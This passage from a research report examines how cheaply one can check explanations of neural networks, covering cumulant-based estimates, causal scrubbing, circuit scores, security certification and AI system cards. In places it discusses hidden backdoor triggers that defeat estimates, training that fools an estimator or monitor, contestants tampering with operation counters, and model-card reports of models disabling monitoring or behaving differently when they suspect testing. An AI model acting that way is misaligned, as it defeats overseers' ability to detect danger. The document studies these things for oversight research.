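A made-up example with two neurons shows where the approximation fails. The neurons receive *x*₁ and 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂, which each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.6. After ReLU, the estimator correctly gives each output a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, but it calculates their covariance as 0.6 × ½ × ½ = 0.15, when the true value is 0.18. If the next neuron takes the ReLU of the first output minus the second, the estimator calculates a variance of 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.38 for that difference and an average output of 0.25. The true average is 0.18. Most of the error arises because the difference does not follow a bell curve. It is exactly zero whenever both neurons are off, about 35% of the time.

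In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions, and the sums roughly follow a bell curve. Covariances between different neurons shrink to about 1/√*n* at width *n*. For more precision, Wu and colleagues track cumulants up to a chosen order *K* and approximate the nonlinear function by polynomials. The squared error then falls as 1/*n*^*K*, but the number of cumulants grows as *n*^*K*. Storing them in factorised form reduces the work by a factor of about *n* when *K* is 3 or more.

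The method depends on careful treatment of cumulants in which the same neuron appears twice. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider, so an error there does not shrink either. Wu and colleagues calculate these terms separately and, for odd *K*, add one summary number from the next order. When they tested the method without these two corrections, the error no longer fell with width and the method was not competitive with sampling.

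### Results on untrained networks

The networks in this study are untrained, with random weights like those a network has just before training starts.

For networks of this kind with a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/*n*². The result holds on average over random weights, so it guarantees nothing about any one network.

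The experiments tested five random ReLU networks for each combination of width, from 4 to 256, and depth, from 2 to 12 hidden layers. Averages over about 17 billion random inputs served as the true averages. The table compares cumulant propagation with sampling that uses the same number of arithmetic operations.

| Networks | Result for cumulant propagation |
|---|---|
| Width 256, 2 hidden layers | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
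| Width 256, 4 hidden layers | About 10 to 100 times better |
| Width 256, 8 hidden layers | Starts to lose to sampling when *K* reaches 4 |
| Narrow networks, especially deep ones | Performs poorly, and a higher *K* can make it worse |

These figures are for the factorised versions in the first three rows. The error of cumulant propagation grows with depth, roughly as the number of layers to the power *K*, while the error of sampling does not. The comparison also counts operations rather than running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the paper, adds that the algorithms often do worse than sampling for the same running time because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware.

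The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last nonlinear step with a threshold, so that a neuron outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. The same amount of computation allows 5,695 sampling runs, and once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695, a sampling estimate is worse than guessing zero. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, about two in a million. It was more accurate than every alternative the team tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

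Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, a developer can train a network to improve its estimated performance. Wu and colleagues used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, and they suggest that the estimates may get worse once the weights are no longer random.

All of these results also rely on inputs that follow a known formula. Inputs such as text come only as a collection of examples, and Wu and colleagues list that case as an open challenge.

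### A public contest on deeper networks

In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, invited the public to improve on these results. In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a program receives the weights of a random ReLU network and must predict the average output of its neurons within a fixed number of operations. The program may use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) specifies networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep and allows 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations for each, enough to run the network roughly 65,000 times.

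Sampling did better in that phase. The organisers write in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". One such method, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), runs every network on the same fixed set of points, chosen so that averaging over them gives the exact answer for simple polynomials. skye_nygaard reports a score 4.2 times better than plain random sampling. The score also rewards unspent computation, and the raw error alone is about 2.7 times lower.

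For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, specifically to make cumulant methods more competitive. The depth-to-width ratio is now 1 to 64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling. Entries close on 17 October 2026. A win for cumulant methods would confirm that they suit wide, shallow networks, but it would not reverse the first-phase result for deep networks.

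AIcrowd also had to protect the contest's measurements. It warns that entrants could hack the program that counts operations, for example by changing the counts in memory, and in the second phase it banned any computation outside that program. It will decide the final ranking on networks that nobody has seen.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) can't judge from prediction error alone whether a method explains anything, because a clever sampling scheme can have the lowest error. For a separate set of prizes, its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour mechanistic ideas over methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants. ARC awards these prizes at its discretion, so this part of the contest depends on people judging a written account of how each method works.

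### Tiny trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The best-studied ones are recurrent networks, which read a list of numbers one at a time and update a few internal values using the same weights at each step. They are trained to output the position of the second-largest number in the list.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | State of understanding |
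|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full, and the estimate roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no competitive estimate |

The smallest model's answer depends on the difference between two output scores, which is linear in the two inputs within each of six wedges of the input plane. In four wedges, comparing two coefficients shows that the answer is always right. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within one part in 2¹¹, which leaves a narrow region where the answer is wrong. The width of this region gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

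This explanation has about 40 bits of surprise: 14 from the signs of the ten weights and the size of four of them, 4 from comparing coefficients in four wedges, and 22 from the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly had to apply about that much optimisation, so it regards the model as fully understood.

The same approach would not work for the 432-weight model, because the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC's researchers instead looked for features and found that one neuron approximately stores the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest, and that several others store the maximum with one number left out. Comparing such values is a sensible way to find the second-largest number, and a network the team built by hand on this principle reaches 99%. But the explanation covers only 5 of the trained model's 16 neurons. Most of the other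 11 have denser connections, and the team has not dealt with the errors in its approximations, which matter more for the more complex neurons.

ARC says matching sampling on this recurrent network would be a major research breakthrough, because neither of ARC's two approaches is enough. Enumerating the pieces takes too much computation, and the features don't yield a numerical estimate. A successful method would have to combine the two approaches largely automatically. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, since the maximum-finding transformers have about 19 times as many weights but also have a fairly complete explanation. Those transformers have one attention step and no other nonlinear part, while the recurrent network applies ReLU ten times in a row.

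ARC has also worked on MLPs with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. It does not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work there, because after training the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones that the method keeps. In 2025, ARC reported that it could supply the missing quantities as advice, but could so far combine them efficiently only when the hidden layer was enormous. In its summary of the 2026 paper, ARC compares the whole programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step would be a rule for updating the advice after each step of training. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

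### When the weights are not random

A mechanistic estimate can be a weaker standard than sampling or a better one, depending on where the randomness comes from. In a sampling check, the checker draws the inputs at random, so the result is valid however the developer chose the weights. Cumulant propagation requires the weights to look random, but they are set by the developer or the training process, and either can depart from randomness in a way that makes the estimate wrong.

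In ARC's catastrophe detector example, the estimated probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, which assumes that three one-in-a-million conditions are independent. Suppose training has left a hidden trigger in the model, and one input in a million contains the trigger and makes all three conditions true. Each condition would still hold for about one input in a million, but the probability of catastrophe would be about 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proof could not contain this error, because it would have to cover the case where the three conditions coincide.

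Optimisation makes such an error more likely than it would be by chance. ARC hopes eventually to train models directly on mechanistic estimates, because an estimate could reflect rare, dangerous inputs that ordinary training may never encounter. But training can lower the estimated probability of catastrophe either by making catastrophe rarer or by finding weights for which the estimate is too low. The presumption of independence does not protect against the second outcome unless the estimator accounts for the structure that training has created.

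ARC's answer is to run the explaining algorithm during training, where it would track how optimisation selected the weights, including any backdoor, and record the relevant structure in the advice. Wu and colleagues likewise expect both trained and adversarially chosen networks to require access to the process that produced them. This is reasonable in principle because a trigger that arose through training leaves traces in the training record. No one has yet shown it working for a fully trained network, even one with 432 weights.

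The reply also means that the estimator relies on advice it is not required to verify. ARC gives a case where verification would be impossible within the time limit. A training process tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by pure luck. The explaining algorithm can report this because it has access to the training process, but no short argument would confirm the report. ARC accepts this because it wants a guarantee of accuracy on average over the randomness of training. A version with verifiable advice would multiply the estimator's time limit by the number of weights, which ARC does not expect to be feasible in practice. For a model with a billion weights, the limit would be a billion times as long as the sampling check that the estimator is meant to match.

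Unverified advice may be good enough for a developer who runs the explaining algorithm honestly. But false advice could make a dangerous model look safe, and an outside overseer would have to supervise the training or repeat it to find out, so such advice is not a checkable explanation. ARC also promises accuracy only on average over randomly chosen questions, because no fixed advice could prepare an estimator for every question. That does not guarantee an accurate answer to a particular question about catastrophe.

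An overseer could still compare the estimates with samples. This would expose bad advice about common behaviour, but sampling already measures common behaviour reliably without advice. It would do little to check a claimed probability of 10⁻¹⁸, because a million samples would probably contain no instance of the behaviour even if its real probability were one in ten million.

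## Experiments on whether wrong explanations pass cheaper checks

An overseer who can't get a proof and doesn't trust a mechanistic estimate can still test an explanation by experiment. Most of these experiments change something inside the network that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, then check whether the output changes. They take little computation and work on language models far too large for the accuracy proofs. Researchers have tried several of these checks on cases where they knew the right answer, and some wrong explanations got perfect scores.

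### Causal scrubbing

The most elaborate ablation test is causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). An explanation in this test is a diagram of steps and a list of which part of the network carries out each step. The test swaps values inside the network wherever the explanation implies that a swap is harmless.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and should output "true" if either of the first two is greater than 3. The explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and a later part combines the results. Part C and the third number don't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test works like this:

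1. Replace A's value with its value on another input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. Replace B's value with its value on another input whose second number is greater than 3.
3. Replace C's value with its value on any input at all.
4. Run the rest of the network on these values and record the result.

The full procedure works backwards from the output and makes every permitted swap at once, including swaps further back inside A and B. It repeats this for many inputs and compares the average performance with that of the untouched network. On the team's scale, 100% means the swaps cause no loss of performance, and 0% means the network performs no better than it would with shuffled answers.

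Redwood Research tried the test on two small transformers. One classifies rows of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The other is a two-layer language model that does "induction", meaning that if "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, it predicts "B".

| Explanation | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Parentheses: which three attention heads matter, and what two of them rely on | 88% |
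| Parentheses: which three heads matter, and what the third relies on | 84% |
| Parentheses: all of these claims together | 72% |
| Induction: the simple account | 35% |
| Induction: the account with several extra routes for information | 86% |

The team had believed its account of the parenthesis network before running the test, and many researchers had accepted the simple account of induction. Filan pointed out in the interview with Gross that causal scrubbing therefore gave people results they didn't want. Buck Shlegeris, a member of the team, later wrote that the test's main contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability a few months afterwards. He suspects one reason few others adopted it is that it makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that the test had worked well on toy models and had largely confirmed an account of modular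 arithmetic.

Nobody knows how high a score should be. A few months after the post, a member of the team admitted being confused about what the scores mean. An explanation that recovers half of the performance might be mostly right with some minor factors missing, or too incomplete to be useful.

The parenthesis explanation combines values from up to 51 inputs in each scrubbed run. Testing it on 10,000 samples would take about half a million runs or partial runs, whereas checking every row of that length by brute force would take more than a trillion. But the test follows each path through the network separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of layers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the approach as often intractable in practice.

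### False explanations with perfect scores

Gross objected that the whole network passes as an explanation of itself. It passes because, when an explanation lists every part and every exact value, the rule for swaps only allows replacing a value with an identical one, which changes nothing. Filan suggested penalizing size by compressing the explanation into something like a zip file and counting the bits, but Gross replied that the shortest description may leave out how the network works.

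Even so, Gross called causal scrubbing "pretty great". He said a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look a lot like it. Such a version would add up the computation needed to show that the explanation matches the network and the computation needed to work out what the explanation predicts.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested causal scrubbing on small hand-built calculations whose workings were known. The method did well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. When all 24 possible orders were proposed as explanations, the error was zero for the right one and generally rose as more of the order was wrong.

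The test failed on a program that makes mistakes. This program adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then wrongly adds 2. Its answers are therefore always off by 2. The false explanation is that the program ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing tests this by swapping in the last number from another list:

| Last number | After the swap | Share of cases | Error in the answer |
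|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1 | The same | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, whereas it would be 6 with shuffled answers, so the false explanation recovers 100% of the performance. Running more samples would only confirm this score.

This kind of cancellation can happen only if the program sometimes errs, because the swaps must improve some answers to offset the ones they make worse. Language models always make some errors, since nobody can predict every next word. Redwood Research had already described a related failure. A network may contain one part that applies a rule of thumb and another that suppresses the rule where it doesn't fit. On data where the rule does fit, an explanation that omits the second part can score too well.

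Looking at individual cases instead of the average would expose the error in the adding program on half of its inputs. Shlegeris suggested going further and choosing the permitted swaps that make the explanation look worst, which brings the test closer to the worst-case ablation used in proofs. But one reply under the post argues that a strict comparison of outputs penalises an explanation for failing to reproduce random interference inside the model, even if the interference has no effect on average. Structureless noise would then lower the scores of good explanations, much as it loosens proved bounds.

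### Circuit scores and the choice of ablation

Most researchers use a simpler ablation test, which keeps a proposed circuit intact and overwrites the rest of the network. The test takes a few runs per prompt, a tiny fraction of the computation a verifier needs.

Miller and colleagues re-examined the best-known circuit in a language model, which a team had found by hand in GPT-2. The task is to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The circuit's faithfulness is *F*/*M* × 100%, where *M* is the full model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong name, and *F* is the same difference when only the circuit is intact. The team that found the circuit reported 87%.

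This figure depends heavily on details of the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Overwrite connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages over many prompts | Lower |
| Overwrite at every position in the sentence, not only where the circuit is inactive | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the averages | Higher |
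| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

Some combinations give scores above 100% or below 0%. The version that best fits the original team's description of its circuit has a median score well above 100%, which means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two used exactly the same method.

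The last row of the table shows how an average can hide failures. In a made-up case with two prompts, the full model prefers the right name by 4 points on the first and 1 point on the second, while the circuit prefers it by 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, although the circuit is off by a point on each prompt. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real circuit, scores varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not for many individual prompts.

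Different ablations test different claims, so not all of this variation is error. Replacing values with zeros destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the mechanism that supplies it. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that information. Miller and colleagues showed the same effect in tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. One connection carries only information about position, so it belongs in the circuit if the test uses zeros but not if it uses values from other inputs, which contain the same positions.

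A circuit score reported without the method used to compute it therefore gives readers very little information. A developer who chooses the method after seeing the results can, by that choice alone, make a mediocre circuit seem to match the model perfectly.

A high score also doesn't mean that every part of the circuit matters. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* describes statistical tests of several published circuits. One circuit passed a test for superfluous connections. Removing 20% of the connections from two others had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

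### Several explanations for one network

A better ablation method wouldn't help if several explanations fit the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two input bits is true.

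A network can compute XOR from simpler steps using different algorithms that give the same answers. It could check that at least one bit is true and that they aren't both true. Or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" separately, and return true if either holds.

Méloux and colleagues tried both common ways of finding an explanation. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret its parts. They searched the possible circuits and found many that compute XOR perfectly on their own. For a given circuit, they also found several ways to read its neurons as logic gates, all consistent with the neurons' actual values.

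The second approach starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. To test a match, the researcher changes an intermediate result in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change to the neurons, and checks whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output. The share of cases in which they do is the interchange accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network. Both reached perfect interchange accuracy, each in several different places in the network.

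XOR has only four possible inputs, so a check can cover them all. The ambiguity therefore doesn't come from too few samples, and repeating the test more carefully wouldn't remove it. It might be less severe in larger networks, where an explanation has to account for more behaviour, but those networks also have far more candidate explanations than anyone can try.

Méloux and colleagues do not conclude that all such explanations are worthless. One response is to stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help someone control it. An overseer could accept that for many purposes. It is less satisfactory when the explanation is meant to show *why* a model behaves well, because two incompatible accounts of the reasons can't both be right. A compact proof doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either, but its accuracy bound holds whichever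 explanation the prover used to find it.

### Feature labels on random networks

Researchers often automate the whole check for sparse autoencoders. One language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a label, such as "names of rivers". The same model or another one then uses the label to predict whether the feature will be active on new passages. If the predictions are accurate, the label gets a high score. This takes some language-model calls per feature, so a laboratory can label thousands of features.

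A network with random weights makes a good control because it has learned nothing, so a check that detects learned mechanisms should give it a low score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report the result of this comparison in their title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. An earlier version was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*.

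This can happen even when the labels are accurate. Even a random transformer turns the same word into the same list of numbers every time before it mixes in the context. An autoencoder can pick up that pattern, and "the word *Paris*" may then be an accurate label for one of its features. But that doesn't show that the network has learned anything about Paris or uses the feature for anything. A high score is evidence of when a feature is active, but little evidence of what the network computes with it.

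The labels may still be good for finding passages on a topic. To test whether they also reflect something the model learned, a researcher can run the same procedure on a randomised copy of the model and count only the difference between the two scores as evidence of learning. Researchers have continued to work on such controls. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, compares autoencoders with random baselines.

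Another reply is to judge features by their usefulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list tasks researchers have tried them on, including removing knowledge from a model and building more robust classifiers. Shlegeris recommends using such tasks in place of faithfulness scores, since he doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toy models. A random network should have much more trouble with tasks that depend on what a model has learned. But a feature can be useful without faithfully explaining the model. For example, a feature that happens to accompany toxic text could help a classifier even if the model ignores that feature when it writes.

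### Written accounts

A person can check a written account by reading it, which takes no computation, but an incomplete account can read as well as a complete one. The simple account of induction is the clearest example here. The original researchers gave six lines of evidence that induction heads were important, and many readers came away with a simple circuit in mind. When Redwood Research turned that circuit into a precise hypothesis, the hypothesis recovered 35% of the performance.

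Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose criteria that would make reading less subjective. One is success on data that the explainer didn't have when writing the account. Another, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is that a good explanation should be hard to vary. They define this with the quantity

log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*),

where Acc(*E*) is the probability that explanation *E* gives to the observed data and *k*(*E*) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers this quantity. "This neuron responds to formal writing" does badly by that standard, because a reader who finds the neuron active on a joke can add "or to irony" and carry on. The formula is difficult to apply to prose, though, since somebody has to decide what probability a sentence gives to the data.

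The induction case shows that experts can accept an explanation that leaves out a lot, but a single case doesn't give an error rate. To measure one, an experimenter would have to plant errors in some explanations, mix them with correct ones, and count how many of the false ones the judges accept. The test would also need explanations written to persuade, because a judge who catches careless errors may still miss deliberate ones.

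### Noise and optimisation

A check can let a false explanation pass by chance or because of a loophole. The difference matters most when someone is searching for an explanation that passes. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 5% of false explanations, at random. If a researcher submits one false explanation, it will probably fail, but a program that submits 100 different ones has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

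If the errors are random, the checker can catch false explanations by repeating the test. A false explanation has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing three independent tests. But a false explanation that passes because of a loophole in the test will pass every time. The cancellation in the adding program and the rival accounts of XOR are both loopholes. The spread in circuit scores between prompts comes mostly from noise and small samples, but the freedom to choose an ablation method is also a loophole.

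Finding a loophole in a check doesn't by itself show that optimisation makes the check worse. In most of these studies, the researchers built a false explanation by hand, listed every candidate, or ran a control, without training anything to deceive the check. The best evidence of damage from a search comes from Hadad and colleagues, whose program looked for small circuits and kept those that passed an ordinary test on three images. The program wasn't designed to deceive the test, but most of the circuits it found failed on inputs very close to those images.

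Miller and colleagues, by contrast, ran three automated circuit-finding methods on two of the compiled transformers, including one that directly optimises a faithfulness score. All three recovered the correct circuit perfectly once the search used the same ablation that defined the correct answer. Optimising against a check that is easy to run can therefore work well when the check measures the right thing, at least in networks this small. The risk of optimising against a flawed check also applies to monitors of AI behaviour, because a model trained to satisfy a monitor may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving well.

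Such searches are likely to become more common. Redwood Research listed automated search among the intended uses of causal scrubbing and had already tried it, and Gross expects AI systems to write explanations in large numbers. An overseer can limit the number of attempts or keep the test inputs secret until the explanation is final. Both measures make it less likely that a wrong explanation passes by luck, and secret inputs would have exposed many of the circuits that fitted only three images. Neither measure would help with the XOR network, because the rival explanations pass on every possible input.

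## What developers, certifiers and regulators have accepted as evidence

An institution might accept a check with known loopholes because a proof costs too much, because no proof is available, or because the weaker check meets its needs. These reasons are hard to tell apart in AI because no frontier developer appears ever to have adopted a standard that requires a proof about a model's behaviour, so there has been no such standard to relax. Computer security has a longer record. Since the 1990s, governments have run a certification scheme whose highest level requires formal verification. The United States later stopped using the levels and explained why.

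### Formal verification in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. The vendor writes a security target, which is a list of claims about the product. A laboratory checks the product against those claims, and a government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. An evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, determines how thorough the check is.

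The table lists each level's name, from Common Criteria (2004), and its number of current certificates in mid-2025, from Common Criteria's *Certified Products List*. Many certificates have a plus sign, as in EAL4+, which means the product also met some requirements beyond its level. The table counts these under the level itself.

| Level | Official name | Current certificates |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | 20 |
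| EAL2 | Structurally tested | 255 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | 102 |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested, and reviewed | 373 |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | 353 |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | 171 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | 5 |
| No numbered level | – | 507 |

Five of the 1,786 certificates (0.3%) are at EAL7. France issued three, and Germany and the Netherlands issued one each. More products may have been certified at EAL7 in the past, since Common Criteria gives no levels for the other 4,417 products, which are in the archive. Even at EAL7, formal verification covers the product's design, and the laboratory still tests the finished product.

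The small number alone doesn't show that cost drove vendors away, because the scheme reserves EAL7 for extremely high risks or for assets valuable enough to justify the expense. In practice, a product's security functions must also be narrow enough to analyse formally, which rules out a full desktop operating system whatever its vendor would pay.

Vendors also get little international credit for going beyond the lower levels. In 2006, the countries in the scheme accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. Under the current rules, described in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, they accept EAL1 and EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product meets a security specification that the countries developed together. An EAL7 certificate without such a specification counts abroad as a much lower one. A vendor that could afford formal verification might still decline it because foreign buyers wouldn't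 recognise the result.

There is still demand for thorough evaluation, however. There are 529 current certificates at EAL5 or above, of which France, Germany and the Netherlands issued 508. Chips and smart cards are the largest product category, with 712 entries, and probably account for most of these certificates. A smart card does a few fixed things, and an attacker can take it home and work on it for months. Vendors have kept paying for expensive checks when the product is that simple and the threat that serious, though they have rarely paid for the most expensive one.

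### Why the United States gave up the levels

From July 2002, US policy required agencies to buy evaluated products for national security systems. The National Information Assurance Partnership, which the National Security Agency manages, ran the evaluations. In March 2006 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the cost and length of an evaluation depended on its level. Vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could start. Of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, ten complained that the listed versions were out of date, and seven said that products they needed weren't on the list.

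Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology* cites a 2004 industry report that put the cost of evaluating a single product at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Vendors routinely waited years. Around 2012, NIAP stopped issuing certificates by level and began testing each product against a protection profile, a list of requirements shared by all products of one type, such as firewalls or mobile phones. None of the 181 current US certificates has a level.

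In its brochure *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023), NIAP promises vendors that the change will bring faster and more predictable evaluations, lower costs and a wider market. NIAP had reason to stress savings because it was promoting the programme to vendors, but the brochure is still direct evidence that a certifier chose a standard partly because it was cheaper.

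Janine Pedersen, then NIAP's director, gave other reasons as well, telling an industry conference that the levels were an attempt to fit every technology at once and had become "much more of a paperwork exercise than actually testing the product". Officials also found that two laboratories could evaluate the same product and reach very different results, depending on what each decided to measure. If that is right, the cheaper check was also better in some ways, because a profile specifies what every laboratory has to test.

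The United States mainly gave up a graded system of documents and reviews. It did not replace proofs with tests, since the GAO describes NIAP's evaluations in 2006 as covering EAL1 to EAL4, and none of those levels requires formal verification.

### The separation kernel profile

The closest case to a government withdrawing a formal standard concerns separation kernels, which are small operating systems that keep programs in isolated compartments and control what information passes between them. The NSA issued a protection profile for them in 2007. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010) describes it as the first profile for "high robustness" products that the US government approved.

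The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011. Its *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* attributes the decision to difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity" on complex commercial computers. The NSA did not single out formal methods as the expensive part, and scalability and complexity are at least as important to the explanation as cost. A kernel small enough to verify still runs on an unverified processor alongside other unverified software, and a larger budget for the kernel wouldn't change that.

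A certificate applies to one version of a product, so each update requires new certification work. Proofs about neural networks have the same drawback, since a retrained network may need a new explanation as well as a new check.

Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) reports that two competing suppliers still disagreed about the withdrawal nine years later. A spokesman for SYSGO, a German supplier, said that NIAP considered profiles at EAL5 and above inadequate because security at those levels depends heavily on where a product runs, which an evaluator can't know in advance. He added that, as far as his company knew, nobody had renewed the certificates since. The marketing director of Green Hills Software, whose operating system was by his account the only one certified under the profile, replied that his company still supplied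 evidence of the same standard to customers who needed it, and that no vulnerabilities had been published for the product. Both companies had a commercial interest in the question, but SYSGO's explanation fits what the NSA did next. The agency continued to recommend separation kernels as a design, but it stopped supporting the certification of operating systems and turned to the argument and evidence for a whole system in its context.

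### What the certificates established

A certificate shows that a product meets the claims in its security target, which the vendor writes. The GAO quotes a US government committee's warning that a place on the list does not by itself mean a product is secure. If the laboratory finds a flaw in a feature, the vendor may fix the flaw or remove the feature from the evaluation. Removing the feature resembles narrowing a theorem until a verifier can prove it, which researchers had to do when they certified circuits around a few images.

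NIAP officials told the GAO that evaluations found software flaws in nearly every product and led to an average of two or three fixes each. But the GAO found that nobody had measured whether the programme made systems more secure. Without that measurement, nobody can tell how much security the United States lost or gained when it changed to profiles.

Thorough evaluation has missed serious flaws too. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) points to critical vulnerabilities in products certified at high assurance levels, including flaws that let attackers recover private encryption keys. High assurance is not the same as formal verification, so these failures are stronger evidence against expensive evaluation in general than against proof. They also give buyers a reasonable basis for doubting that the next assurance level is worth its price.

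### Interpretability in Anthropic's testing

AI developers publish much of their safety evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic used interpretability extensively in its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an unofficial guide to the card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Some of the autoencoder's features appeared to represent concepts such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic then used gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number affects another, to identify the features that influenced the model's behaviour.

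Anthropic also used the features to search transcripts from the model's training. *Section 4b* of the same guide describes an automated procedure that periodically sampled transcripts and picked out those in which a feature of concern was in the top 1% of activity. It then grouped these transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. In one reported episode, the feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model was searching for something it needed for its task.

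If a feature leads a reviewer to a transcript in which the model misbehaves, the transcript is evidence of misbehavior even if the feature's label is wrong. Low activation of a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" is much weaker evidence that the model isn't manipulating anyone, because the autoencoder may lack the relevant feature.

Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes another test, in which Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it recognised it was being tested without mentioning it. The company then suppressed the internal representations involved and observed whether the model's behaviour changed. This intervention is related to ablation and shares its limits, but it addresses whether a model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching, which tests of outputs alone cannot settle.

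### OpenAI's evidence for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies heavily on observed behaviour. In the largest alignment test, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, gave the model the conversation up to the last step, and let it continue in a simulated workspace. A monitoring model then graded the resulting actions for severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at that level, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, which covers actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan.

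This is a sampling check, so its strength is easy to calculate. If an event doesn't occur in *N* independent trials, its rate is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. For 54,218 tasks, that upper bound is about 1 in 18,000. The bound holds only if the monitor recognises every severity-4 action and the tasks resemble those the model will be given in use.

The second assumption is doubtful because the model can react to being tested. Astra's written reasoning referred to a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI repeated the comparison without the cases where either model's reasoning mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags. But this doesn't exclude cases where a model recognized a possible evaluation without writing about it. A week after publication, OpenAI added a statement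 that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

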